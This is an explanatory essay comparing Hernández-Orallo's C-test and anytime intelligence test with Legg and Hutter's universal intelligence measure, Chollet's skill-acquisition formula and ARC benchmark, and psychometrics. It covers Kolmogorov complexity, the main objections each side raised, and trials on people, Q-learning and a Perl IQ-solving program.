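# How Hernández-Orallo's measurement of intelligence compares with Legg and Hutter, Chollet and psychometrics

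## Background: the C-test and universal intelligence

José Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist who works on measuring the intelligence of people, animals and machines on common terms. He is a research professor at Cambridge and a professor, on partial leave, at the Valencian Research Institute for AI. Since the late 1990s he has looked for tests whose questions and scores derive from the theory of computation, so that intelligence doesn't have to be measured against the average human. He developed much of the theory with David Dowe of Monash University. In his early papers he defined intelligence as the ability to comprehend, by which he meant finding the dominant pattern in a body of evidence.

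Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark of grid puzzles, defines it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had.

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, is much older than any of this work and has never settled on one definition of intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Some later psychologists identify it with the g factor, the single statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Psychometrics also includes item response theory, a family of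 statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of answers.

An IQ score places a person within a population whose mean is 100 by convention. Legg and Hutter objected that this makes little sense for machines, whose range of performance is enormous and shifts with every advance in technology. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe raised the same objection in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), noting that it is unclear which machines to average over. Both pairs wanted an absolute scale, and each based its own on Kolmogorov complexity.

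### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate it with the string 1010101010101010, which a program can produce by printing "10" eight times. The program would hardly be longer if the string continued for a million digits. For a string recording a million coin tosses, the shortest program almost always has to spell out more or less every digit.

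The length of a program depends on the language, so K is defined only relative to a reference machine, the universal computer for which the programs are written. Any universal computer can simulate any other by first running a translator, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of the translator, whatever the string. This difference hardly matters for long strings, but for a string of sixteen digits the translator may well be longer than the program.

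Objects can also be weighted by 2^-K, so that each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An object with a K of 5 gets a weight of 1/32, and one with a K of 15 gets 1/32,768. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea, giving more credence to the shorter explanations among those that fit the data. The choice of reference machine affects the weights more than it affects K, because a difference of ten bits in K changes the weight by a factor of 1,024.

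No program can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a given string means ruling out every shorter program, and we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. A common remedy is Levin's Kt, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time, in computing steps, to its length in bits. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 (2^10) steps scores 30. This makes the search finite, because once a program scoring 30 has been found, no program that is longer than 30 bits or takes more than 2^30 steps can beat it.

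### The C-test

Legg and Hutter trace the idea of an intelligence test based on this theory to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in 1982. Hernández-Orallo writes in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) that the C-test was the first such test to be implemented. He and Minaya-Collado published the C-test, whose C stands for comprehension, in 1998, and he returned to it in "Beyond the Turing Test" in 2000.

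On paper the test looks much like the letter series in an IQ test. The test-taker sees the start of a series and has to continue it:

| Series | Answer | Complexity (Kt) |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j, … | m | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g | 12 |
| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d | 14 |

The first series moves three letters forward each time. The second interleaves two series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other forwards (a, c, e). Another type of question puts the gap in the middle of the series instead of at the end.

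The C-test differs from IQ tests in how the difficulty of its questions is determined. A computer generates the series and calculates the Kt of each one, so the difficulty of every question is fixed before anyone attempts it. Psychologists usually have to infer a question's difficulty from the number of people who get it wrong.

Hernández-Orallo admitted only series with one clearly best explanation. The pattern has to account for every letter without exceptions, and no other exceptionless pattern of similar complexity may fit. Legg and Hutter give the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, which nearly everyone would continue with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 10 is preferable because "add two" is far simpler. If two patterns of about equal complexity fitted a series and led to different answers, marking one of them wrong would be arbitrary.

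This rule also makes the result somewhat less dependent on the choice of reference machine. If the best explanation is far shorter than its rivals, a different machine can add or remove a few bits from each without changing which one is shortest. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the restriction minimises both problems but does not completely solve either.

A test-taker's score on the C-test is the sum of the shares of series they solved at each difficulty level. The formula can give harder levels more weight or weight all levels equally. When Hernández-Orallo gave the test to people, their results correlated with their IQ scores.

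### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what these had in common. They found that the definitions describe an individual who has a goal and deals with some outside situation, but cannot know everything that may happen. To express this mathematically, they borrowed the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards replace instructions because a tester cannot assume that a dog or a program understands what it should do.

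One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. On each round the player guesses how many heads the toss will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward summed over all environments of this general kind:

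Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. Each μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. This keeps the total finite, so they do not have to choose a rate at which later rewards lose value. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and 2^-K(μ) is its weight.

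The weights must be unequal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because an agent that has seen little of its environment will usually have many hypotheses that fit, and it is sensible to prefer the simplest. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for doing so.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low on this measure. Its V is very high in the environment that consists of playing chess, but a program for the rules of chess is fairly long, so that environment has a very small weight. If the program took, say, 500 bits, perfect play would add only 2^-500 to the total. Deep Blue achieves next to nothing in nearly all other environments.

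Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner. This agent keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can learn simple regularities in many environments, including the very simple ones that have most of the weight in the measure. So it ranks above both Deep Blue and an agent that only acts at random.

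Somewhat better learners rank higher by the same reasoning. Suppose an environment gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The basic learner cannot exploit this because its table ignores its own last action, but an agent that remembers two steps back can. An agent that also plans two steps ahead does better still in environments where it must give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next turn. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, is at the top of the scale. It weights every computable environment by 2^-K and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, no agent can score higher, but no computer can run AIXI exactly.

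Legg and Hutter argue for this ranking in general terms and do not calculate a score for any of these agents. The ranking also depends on a reasonable choice of reference machine. Deep Blue could do rather well if the reference machine had chess built in as a very short instruction. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple, but they had no full solution.

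Legg and Hutter state that they are offering a definition and "not a practical test of machine intelligence". K is not computable, and nobody can run an agent through infinitely many environments. They don't think this counts against the definition. Mathematicians likewise define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, although they can only check a sequence for a limited number of regularities. If they defined randomness by those checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. For a future test of intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results by complexity, with Kt or something similar in place of K. They cite the C-test as evidence that such a substitution can work.

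### The two tables

Legg and Hutter's paper already discussed Hernández-Orallo's work generously. They describe the C-test as related to universal intelligence and, as far as they knew, the only formal definition of intelligence to have produced a usable test. In a comparison of eleven tests and definitions, they rate the C-test, but not their own measure, as practical. Universal intelligence gets a "yes" on every other criterion, while the C-test gets a "no" for being dynamic and a "debatable" for validity and generality.

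Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test is that it is static. The letters of a series stay the same whatever the test-taker does, so the environment is passive. In an active environment, actions affect what happens next. AIXI extends Solomonoff's theory of prediction from passive environments to active ones, and Legg and Hutter suggest that universal intelligence "could be viewed as generalising the C-Test" in the same way. They note that this comparison glosses over some technicalities.

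Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reprinted the table in 2010 and followed it with a version of their own, captioned as a "clarification". It has an additional column, which separates definitions from tests:

| Environment | Universal agent (both versions) | "Universal test" in Legg and Hutter | "Universal definition" in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe | "Universal test" in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
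| Passive | Solomonoff's prediction | C-test | Comprehension ability, based on the C-test; inductive ability | C-test; Turing test with added induction problems |
| Active | AIXI | Universal intelligence | Universal intelligence | ? |

Dowe and Hajek proposed the Turing test with induction problems in 1997, independently of the C-test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe ran the *Anytime Universal Intelligence* (anYnt) project from 2009 to 2011, and its web page lists that proposal, the C-test and universal intelligence as a single line of work.

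There was no real disagreement about the question mark. Legg and Hutter had listed their measure as a "universal test" in the table while denying in the text that it was one, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that they "admit" as much. The two pairs did disagree about whether the definition or the test should come first. Legg and Hutter think one should state the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for successively better approximations. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that a general and well-founded formal test provides a definition, but a definition does not by itself provide a means of measurement. In the rest of their paper, they try to replace the question mark with an anytime test, an adaptive test that an examiner can stop at any moment and that becomes more precise the longer it runs.

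They also present the C-test as the earlier work, calling it a "static precursor" of universal intelligence and describing Legg and Hutter's work as an interactive variant of their own. They point out that Hernández-Orallo had already suggested an interactive C-test in 2000, with questions given one at a time and rewards and penalties as a possible form of feedback.

At this stage, both sides accepted that universal intelligence extends the C-test. Hernández-Orallo (2015) withdrew his agreement in *C-tests revisited*. He argues that in a letter series the task and the solution are the same program, the one that generates the letters, so they have the same complexity. In an active environment the task and the solution are different, and a very complex environment may have a very simple solution. A proper extension of the C-test would therefore have to grade environments by the complexity of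 their solutions, which Υ does not do.

Legg and Hutter had already recognized the distinction between complexity and difficulty in 2007. They describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and they agree that it is complex but easy. They still weighted environments by complexity because they understand Occam's razor to apply to an agent's hypotheses about its environment, not to its plans for getting reward.

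## Theory: what Hernández-Orallo and Chollet each changed in the definition

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued in 2010 that sampling environments and replacing K with something computable would not be enough to turn Υ into a test, because the test would still have Υ's other problems.

### Objections to universal intelligence

The weight 2^-K strongly favors simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 or less, have some 95% of the weight. There is hardly anything to learn in an environment that four bits can describe, and the choice of reference machine determines which environments have such short descriptions. An agent that did well in complex environments but badly in these would get a low score. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed leaving out all environments below a minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and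 Dowe object that nobody knows where to set the minimum, and that the remaining environments would be no use for testing agents of low intelligence. They propose instead to give every environment in the sample an equal share of the score, and to use the agent's results to set the complexity of the next one.

In many environments, the agent's actions also make no difference. An environment that always shows the same thing and gives the same reward has a very short program, so it is likely to turn up in any sample that favors simple environments. It adds the same amount to every agent's Υ score and so does not affect the ranking, but it wastes time in a test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admit only reward-sensitive environments. At every point, the agent must have at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. Mistakes can still be irreversible: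 an agent may go through the wrong door and never get back, as long as its actions still affect its rewards on the other side. Draughts fails this condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does. It would meet the condition if losing in 45 moves scored better than losing in 25.

Some environments would keep the agent waiting for hours between turns. To exclude them, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt Levin's Kt complexity. Their version adds the length of the environment's program and the logarithm of the longest time the environment takes to respond to any action, up to a set number of turns.

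Another problem is that rewards in Υ are never negative, so even an agent that acts at random accumulates them. Legg and Hutter also limit the total reward to 1, so the average reward per turn tends to 0 as the number of turns grows. Most of the reward typically comes in the first few turns, which favors hasty agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop the limit. They let each reward range from -1 to 1, take the average instead of the sum, and require environments to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected average reward of 0.

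In one of their examples, a robot sees three cells and has a button for each. One cell contains a white ball, one contains a black ball and one is empty. The robot earns 1 for pressing the white ball's button, -1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty cell's. On each turn the environment picks one of four arrangements with equal probability:

| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
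|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | -1/4 | -1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 earns 1/2 per turn, because the white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is. A robot that always presses button 2 or always presses button 3 earns -1/4. A robot that presses buttons at random earns the average of the three, which is 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that learns to follow the white ball earns 1.

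Finally, Υ ignores how long an agent takes to choose an action. Legg and Hutter left time out deliberately, arguing that we would not think a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that ignoring time makes intelligent systems look easier to build than they are, since exhaustive search would then be an acceptable method. They give the agent a fixed period of physical time in each environment and average its rewards. An agent could inflate a plain average by acting at random until it got lucky and then stopping. To prevent this, they discard the latest rewards in proportion to the time the agent has been idle. If it takes ten actions in the first six seconds of a minute and then stops, only the first reward counts.

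Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test, which answers several of these objections. If nobody has to run Υ, infinite sums and wasted environments do no harm, and agents can be ranked without setting chance performance at 0. The reply is less helpful on the weights, because even an exact value of Υ, calculated with unlimited computing power, would depend mostly on a handful of trivial environments. Legg and Hutter want simple environments to count for more because of Occam's razor, but Occam's razor does not require the weight to halve with every additional bit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point to a scheme by the computer scientist Chris Wallace in which the weights decline very slowly and still add up to 1.

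### The anytime test

An examiner still has to decide how complex the environments should be and how long the agent should spend in each. Settings that suit a mouse would not suit a person, but scores from different settings would not be comparable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took their solution from adaptive testing in psychometrics, in which a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. Ordinary adaptive tests use earlier test-takers' results to establish how difficult the questions are, whereas the anytime test uses calculated complexity.

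The test begins at complexity level 1 with a period of one microsecond, because the examiner may know nothing about the agent. In each round, the agent enters a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that it has not seen before and stays for the current period. The level then changes by half the agent's average reward times the current level. At level 10, for example, an average of 0.4 moves the agent up to level 12, and an average of -0.4 moves it down to level 8. The period grows by half after every round, whatever the result. The agent's score is the mean of its results in all rounds so far, so the examiner can stop the test at any moment and still have a score.

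After 34 rounds the period has grown to about a second, and all the rounds so far have taken only about two seconds in total. A person is too slow to act in most of them and scores 0, while a fast program may already be earning rewards. The early zeros matter less as the test goes on, so speed affects the score a lot in a short test but little in a long one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts turns instead of seconds. An agent that does badly on the timed version but well on this one is intelligent but slow.

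Making the change in difficulty proportional to the reward prevents a form of cheating. Otherwise, an agent could score well in an easy environment, narrowly fail the next one to return to the easy level, and keep repeating this. Under the proportional rule, it can return to easy environments only by taking large losses, which lower its score.

One weakness is that the score does not include the level the agent has reached. If an agent does no better than chance above a certain level, it earns nothing more once it gets there, and its score drifts towards 0 however high the level is. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect capable agents to go on earning rewards because complex environments contain simpler ones. For example, an environment might behave in one simple way if the agent's first action is "left" and in another if it is "right". They had not yet confirmed that this effect is strong enough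 under their measure of complexity.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that good performance, on any number of tasks, is evidence of intelligence only if we know how the system acquired it. Developers can produce high performance by giving a system unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the intelligence of its engineers.

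Chollet thanks Hernández-Orallo for comments on the draft and recommends his 2017 book as a survey of AI evaluation. He also draws on Hernández-Orallo's article *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, including its observation that AI systems had come to perform many tasks without being intelligent. Chollet writes that the field has largely ignored the results and recommendations of both works, which he considers a mistake. He compares the anytime test to his own idea of a "teacher" program that keeps setting a learner new tasks at a suitable level. He is more critical of the C-test because a program generates its questions, so a developer who reconstructed the program could solve them all.

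Chollet and Hernández-Orallo describe the relation between their definitions differently. Chollet knew of three earlier definitions based on Kolmogorov complexity (the C-test, AIXI and Υ) and calls his own "a very different perspective". In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), Hernández-Orallo counts both Υ and Chollet's measure among the proposals that followed the C-test's approach.

In Chollet's scheme, an intelligent system goes through training on a task and produces a program for it. The program then faces new situations, and its average score there is the skill. Chollet insists that only the system can be intelligent, and that the program is merely its output. His other quantities depend on three things:

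- S is the shortest program that does well enough in the new situations.
- T is the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
- I is the system as it was before training.

He writes K(S | I) for the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has I to work from (his own symbol for K is H). The priors are the share of the solution that the system already has at the start:

Priors = (K(S) − K(S | I)) / K(S)

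Generalization difficulty is the share that is still missing when both the initial system and the best training program are available:

Generalization difficulty = K(S | T, I) / K(S)

Experience is the information the system receives during training, again as a proportion of K(S). Chollet counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. If a fast learner absorbs everything in ten steps, another ninety repetitive steps add nothing to its experience, whereas all hundred steps count for a slow learner that needs them.

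For a single task, the formula is roughly:

Intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version also averages over the possible courses of training and over a chosen set of tasks, weighting each task by how much the tester values it.

Suppose that two systems reach the same skill, which we can set at 1, on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. System A starts with 10 of those bits, and 50 are still missing after taking the training program into account. System B starts with 70, and only 20 are still missing. System A needs four times as much experience:

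| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Intelligence | 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1.0 | 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.25 |

System B needed less practice, but its developers had supplied most of the solution, so Chollet's formula scores it a quarter as high as System A. Υ has no term for priors, so it could not separate the two by their final skill. Υ also counts the rewards an agent earns while learning, but this would probably favor System B, which had a head start.

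Υ penalizes built-in knowledge only indirectly, in that specialists such as Deep Blue score low on it. This penalty disappears when a test consists of a known list of tasks, because developers can then prepare their system for every task.

Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Υ, because it also depends on K and on finding the shortest solution to each task. He concedes that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He also leaves out computing time and energy, although he expects them to matter in some applications. Legg and Hutter excluded efficiency from their definition. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe added efficient use of time, and Chollet made efficient use of information the core of his definition.

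### What makes a task hard

Legg and Hutter weight an environment by the length of its description and explicitly not by its difficulty, which they take to be the complexity of its simplest good solution. Hernández-Orallo later built his work on the effort of finding a solution. In 2010 he and Dowe were still choosing environments by complexity, but they warned that a complex environment may not be difficult. In one of their examples, the agent has two actions to choose from on each turn and meets something complex only after one particular sequence of n actions, so an agent that acts at random has one chance in 2^n of finding it. Go is the opposite case, because its rules are easier to learn than those of chess but it is hard to play well.

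Kt is one way to measure this effort. Suppose a computer searches for a solution by trying all programs, giving more time to shorter ones. The search takes roughly 2^Kt steps, where Kt is the solution's value. A solution with a Kt of 30 therefore takes about a thousand times as long to find as one with a Kt of 20.

Section 8.6 of Hernández-Orallo's 2017 book defines difficulty as the effort needed to construct a solution. Chollet cites this definition as related to his own notion, but adds that this kind of difficulty is independent of generalization. In his example, a learner sees the number -0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "greater than 0", but it fails on the next number, -0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stored the earlier numbers and copied the label of the nearest one would get this right. Chollet concludes that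 the simplest program that fits the past may do poorly on future cases. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, wanted to reward agents for preferring the simplest explanation.

The three notions can give quite different verdicts on the same task:

| Task | Length of description | Effort of finding a solution | Generalization difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complex world that always gives the maximum reward | High | Very low | None |
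| Go, where practice has already required everything the test will | Low | High | Low |
| Chollet's three numbers | Low | Low | Above zero |

A test based on Hernández-Orallo's notion can show how hard a problem an agent can solve. It won't necessarily show whether the agent can generalize beyond what it has seen, because a powerful enough computer can find some very difficult solutions by search alone.

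### A human frame of reference

Chollet objects to both Υ and universal psychometrics, Hernández-Orallo's proposal to measure the mental abilities of any human, animal or machine. He describes both as attempts to reject anthropocentrism altogether and measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale. In his view, a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested people on running, swimming and throwing, we would expect the results to correlate, and we could extract a general factor of fitness. But a very fit person would still be helpless in the deep ocean or on Venus. Chollet thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited sense. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the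 simplest possible rules. The g factor cannot reveal such limits, because psychologists only use tests that humans can do.

Chollet's formula doesn't refer to humans, however. The tester chooses the tasks and decides how much each is worth, so they could choose tasks suited to an octopus. Chollet prefers human tasks because he believes they are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He accepts that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and have value.

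His description fits the aims of the 2010 paper fairly well. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that was not anthropomorphic and could give any present or future system a single score. The test itself is more flexible, because the examiner supplies the class of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest restricting it to mazes, board games or sequence prediction, and an examiner could also choose tasks that matter to humans. But they offer these restricted versions for measuring specialized abilities. For general intelligence, they still want an unbiased universal machine to generate the environments.

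The criticism that Hernández-Orallo measures intelligence on a single scale applies less to his other work. In 2000, he had already called for tests that measure several abilities. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, he proposes a list of 14 abilities after reviewing classifications from both human testing and AI, so he does draw on human psychology for ideas.

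In 2020, Hernández-Orallo argued against measuring AI against human performance. He was discussing AI benchmarks in general and did not mention Chollet's objection there. In CIFAR-10, a well-known test of image recognition, people supplied the correct labels, so a machine can outperform the average person only by agreeing more often with other people. In the video game Pac-Man, an AI system reached the maximum of 999,990 points, almost four times the best human score of 266,330. He considers this ratio meaningless because the scale of points is arbitrary.

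He prefers tasks like diagnosing brain cancer, where the correct answer depends on whether the patient develops the disease within, say, five years, not on what doctors predicted. He admits this is not always possible. It is hard to imagine judging a translation without reference to human readers.

This argument is about using human performance as a standard, whereas Chollet is mainly concerned with which tasks to include and what prior knowledge to assume. The two positions are partly compatible, because a tester could choose tasks that matter to humans and still grade their difficulty without reference to human results. Chollet wants to compare machines with humans, but he sees no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit.

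Hernández-Orallo and Chollet still disagree about tasks that no human can do. Hernández-Orallo thinks a test must include them if it is to measure systems that surpass us, and he suggests letting machines set and judge the questions. Chollet doubts that we can make sense of intelligence so far outside human concerns. Other researchers have since discussed whether humans should be the standard of comparison. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports that an August 2026 article in *Science* argued that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of artificial general intelligence, and called for a different way of evaluating progress.

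## Experiments: the tests given to people and machines

### The C-test and a 960-line program

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave people the C-test and some IQ tests in the late 1990s. They used series with a complexity between 7 and 14, because simpler ones looked trivial and even the two researchers found more complex ones hard. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, recall a strong correlation between the results, though they give no figure and call the procedure amateur. They also concede that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the correlation suggests that the C-test works much like an IQ test for people, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists in finding patterns.

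In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a computer program that could take IQ tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester's work, with about 960 lines of Perl and a list of 25,143 words. The program could answer two main types of question: filling in a missing letter or number, and finding a prefix or suffix that completes several words. For number series, it checked a short list of patterns, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, squares and cubes. The list also included a few hybrids like 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2. For types of question it could not handle, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from random guessing. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some tests.

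The program could also score slightly better than people on the C-test, and it solved some of the more complex series. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that their research plan "was hit by a fatal torpedo". They think the result refuted the hope of using such exercises to test machines, but not the theory that connects the exercises with learning. The Perl program succeeded partly because it had to search only the few families of patterns that its programmer had put in. The Kt of a series reflects the effort of searching through all possible programs for the pattern, so a series with a high Kt could still be easy for the Perl program. Chollet would count the built-in families as priors.

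Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were replying to the psychologist Douglas Detterman. In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Detterman challenged AI researchers to give their systems IQ tests and offered to help develop a new set of tests. He would call a program truly intelligent only if its developers had not seen the types of test in advance.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were sure that psychologists could find IQ questions that the average person passes and the Perl program fails. They thought such a selection would work like a CAPTCHA, a problem that people find easy and current computers can't solve, such as the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Designers have to replace a CAPTCHA once computers can solve it. Questions chosen this way would separate people from the machines of the day, but they would not necessarily measure intelligence.

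IQ tests assume many abilities that nearly all humans share, but a machine may complete number series without having any of them. The g factor doesn't help identify which questions would be hard for machines. In people, completing series is closely related to g and arithmetic is less so, but computers could do both. Reading distorted letters probably has little to do with g, and computers were bad at it. Researchers can't simply calculate a new g factor for machines, because there is no natural population of machines to sample, and a programmer can build one that fails easy questions and passes difficult ones.

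Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the difficulty of questions has to come from theory, and that a test for an unknown machine must suit any kind of subject. They still recommended IQ tests for people, and thought some of these tests were much better than any AI researchers had developed.

### The anytime test: people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the anytime test to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning program, and to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation and corrects it after every move. It is similar to the basic learner that Legg and Hutter had ranked above Deep Blue, but somewhat more capable.

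The test was a game on a board of connected cells. On each turn, the player moved to a neighboring cell or stayed put. Two characters, Good and Evil, also moved around the board, repeating the same sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The player could see both characters but had to work out which was which, and then where Good would go next. As in the original design, rewards ranged from -1 to 1 and random moves earned 0 on average.

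Each test had seven boards, with three to nine cells. Players got 20 moves on the smallest board and 80 on the largest, 350 in all, which the researchers expected to take a person about 20 minutes. They left out two central features of the anytime test, the adjustment of difficulty to the player's results and the measurement of speed. They generated 20 tests and gave each one to a person and to Q-learning:

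| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | -0.257 | -0.444 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). The researchers estimated a board's complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed and measuring the length of the result. Both people and Q-learning earned less when the sequence was more complex, as the theory predicts. The trial also showed that people and a program can take the same test, with only the display adapted to each.

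Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the similar averages as evidence against the test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they had expected a valid test to show a large difference between people and Q-learning. Their view of Q-learning was not based on the test, and someone who defined intelligence as whatever the test measures could have accepted the result. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had wanted a test that could place people and machines on one scale, and they could not believe the ranking it produced.

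Q-learning had an advantage in the trial because the researchers had tuned its two settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 practice sessions, whereas the people had only the instructions. But people could carry over what they had learned from one board to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted that longer tests with more complex boards would have helped the people, because people already found some of the sequences very hard and Q-learning improves with more moves.

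The researchers suspected that their choice of environments had limited people's advantage. Sampling by simplicity produces mostly simple patterns, and even the complex boards lacked rich interaction because Good and Evil never reacted to what the player did. People had little chance to use abilities such as building on earlier knowledge or dealing with others. The trial used a much narrower range of environments than Υ covers, so it can't refute Υ directly. But Υ gives most of its weight to even simpler environments, where people would have still less room to show an advantage.

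In the same year, the group proposed a way of choosing more realistic environments, which anYnt lists as the "Darwin-Wallace distribution". The 2011 paper also suggested the name "universal psychometrics".

Legg and Joel Veness also published a practical approximation of Υ in 2011, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They followed the plan that Legg and Hutter had sketched in 2007, using randomly generated programs as environments. They tested only artificial agents, so they could not have run into the problem that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found. Random behavior scored lowest, Q-learning came in the middle and an approximation of AIXI scored highest, much as Legg and Hutter's informal ranking would suggest. The result shows that sampling can turn Υ into a usable comparison of algorithms. It is weaker evidence that Υ measures intelligence, because AIXI has the highest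 possible Υ by construction, so a good approximation of it ought to do well.

### ARC and its three versions

Chollet published the first version of ARC with his definition of intelligence in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one puzzle, any area enclosed by green cells turns yellow. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell correct.

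The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It covers objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world.

In ARC, as in the C-test, the test-taker has to find the rule behind a few examples. But Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand and kept some of them secret. A developer therefore has no generator to reconstruct, and can't list the patterns in advance, as Sanghi and Dowe's programmer did, without guessing what the secret puzzles contain. The drawback is that ARC has no calculated difficulty, so its designers have to try the puzzles on people to find out which ones they can solve.

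The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the scores of OpenAI's language models on ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark's first version, rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computing as a lower-compute one.

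ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, in the same format but with puzzles that were harder for AI. In that year's competition, which limited how much computing the entries could use, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner a year later reached 91.25%.

In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a set of permitted actions, but has to work out the rules and the goal without any explanation. ARC thus moved from passive to active environments, as Legg and Hutter had done when they extended the idea behind the C-test. Unlike the players in the 2011 trial, ARC-AGI-3 players do not receive a reward after each move.

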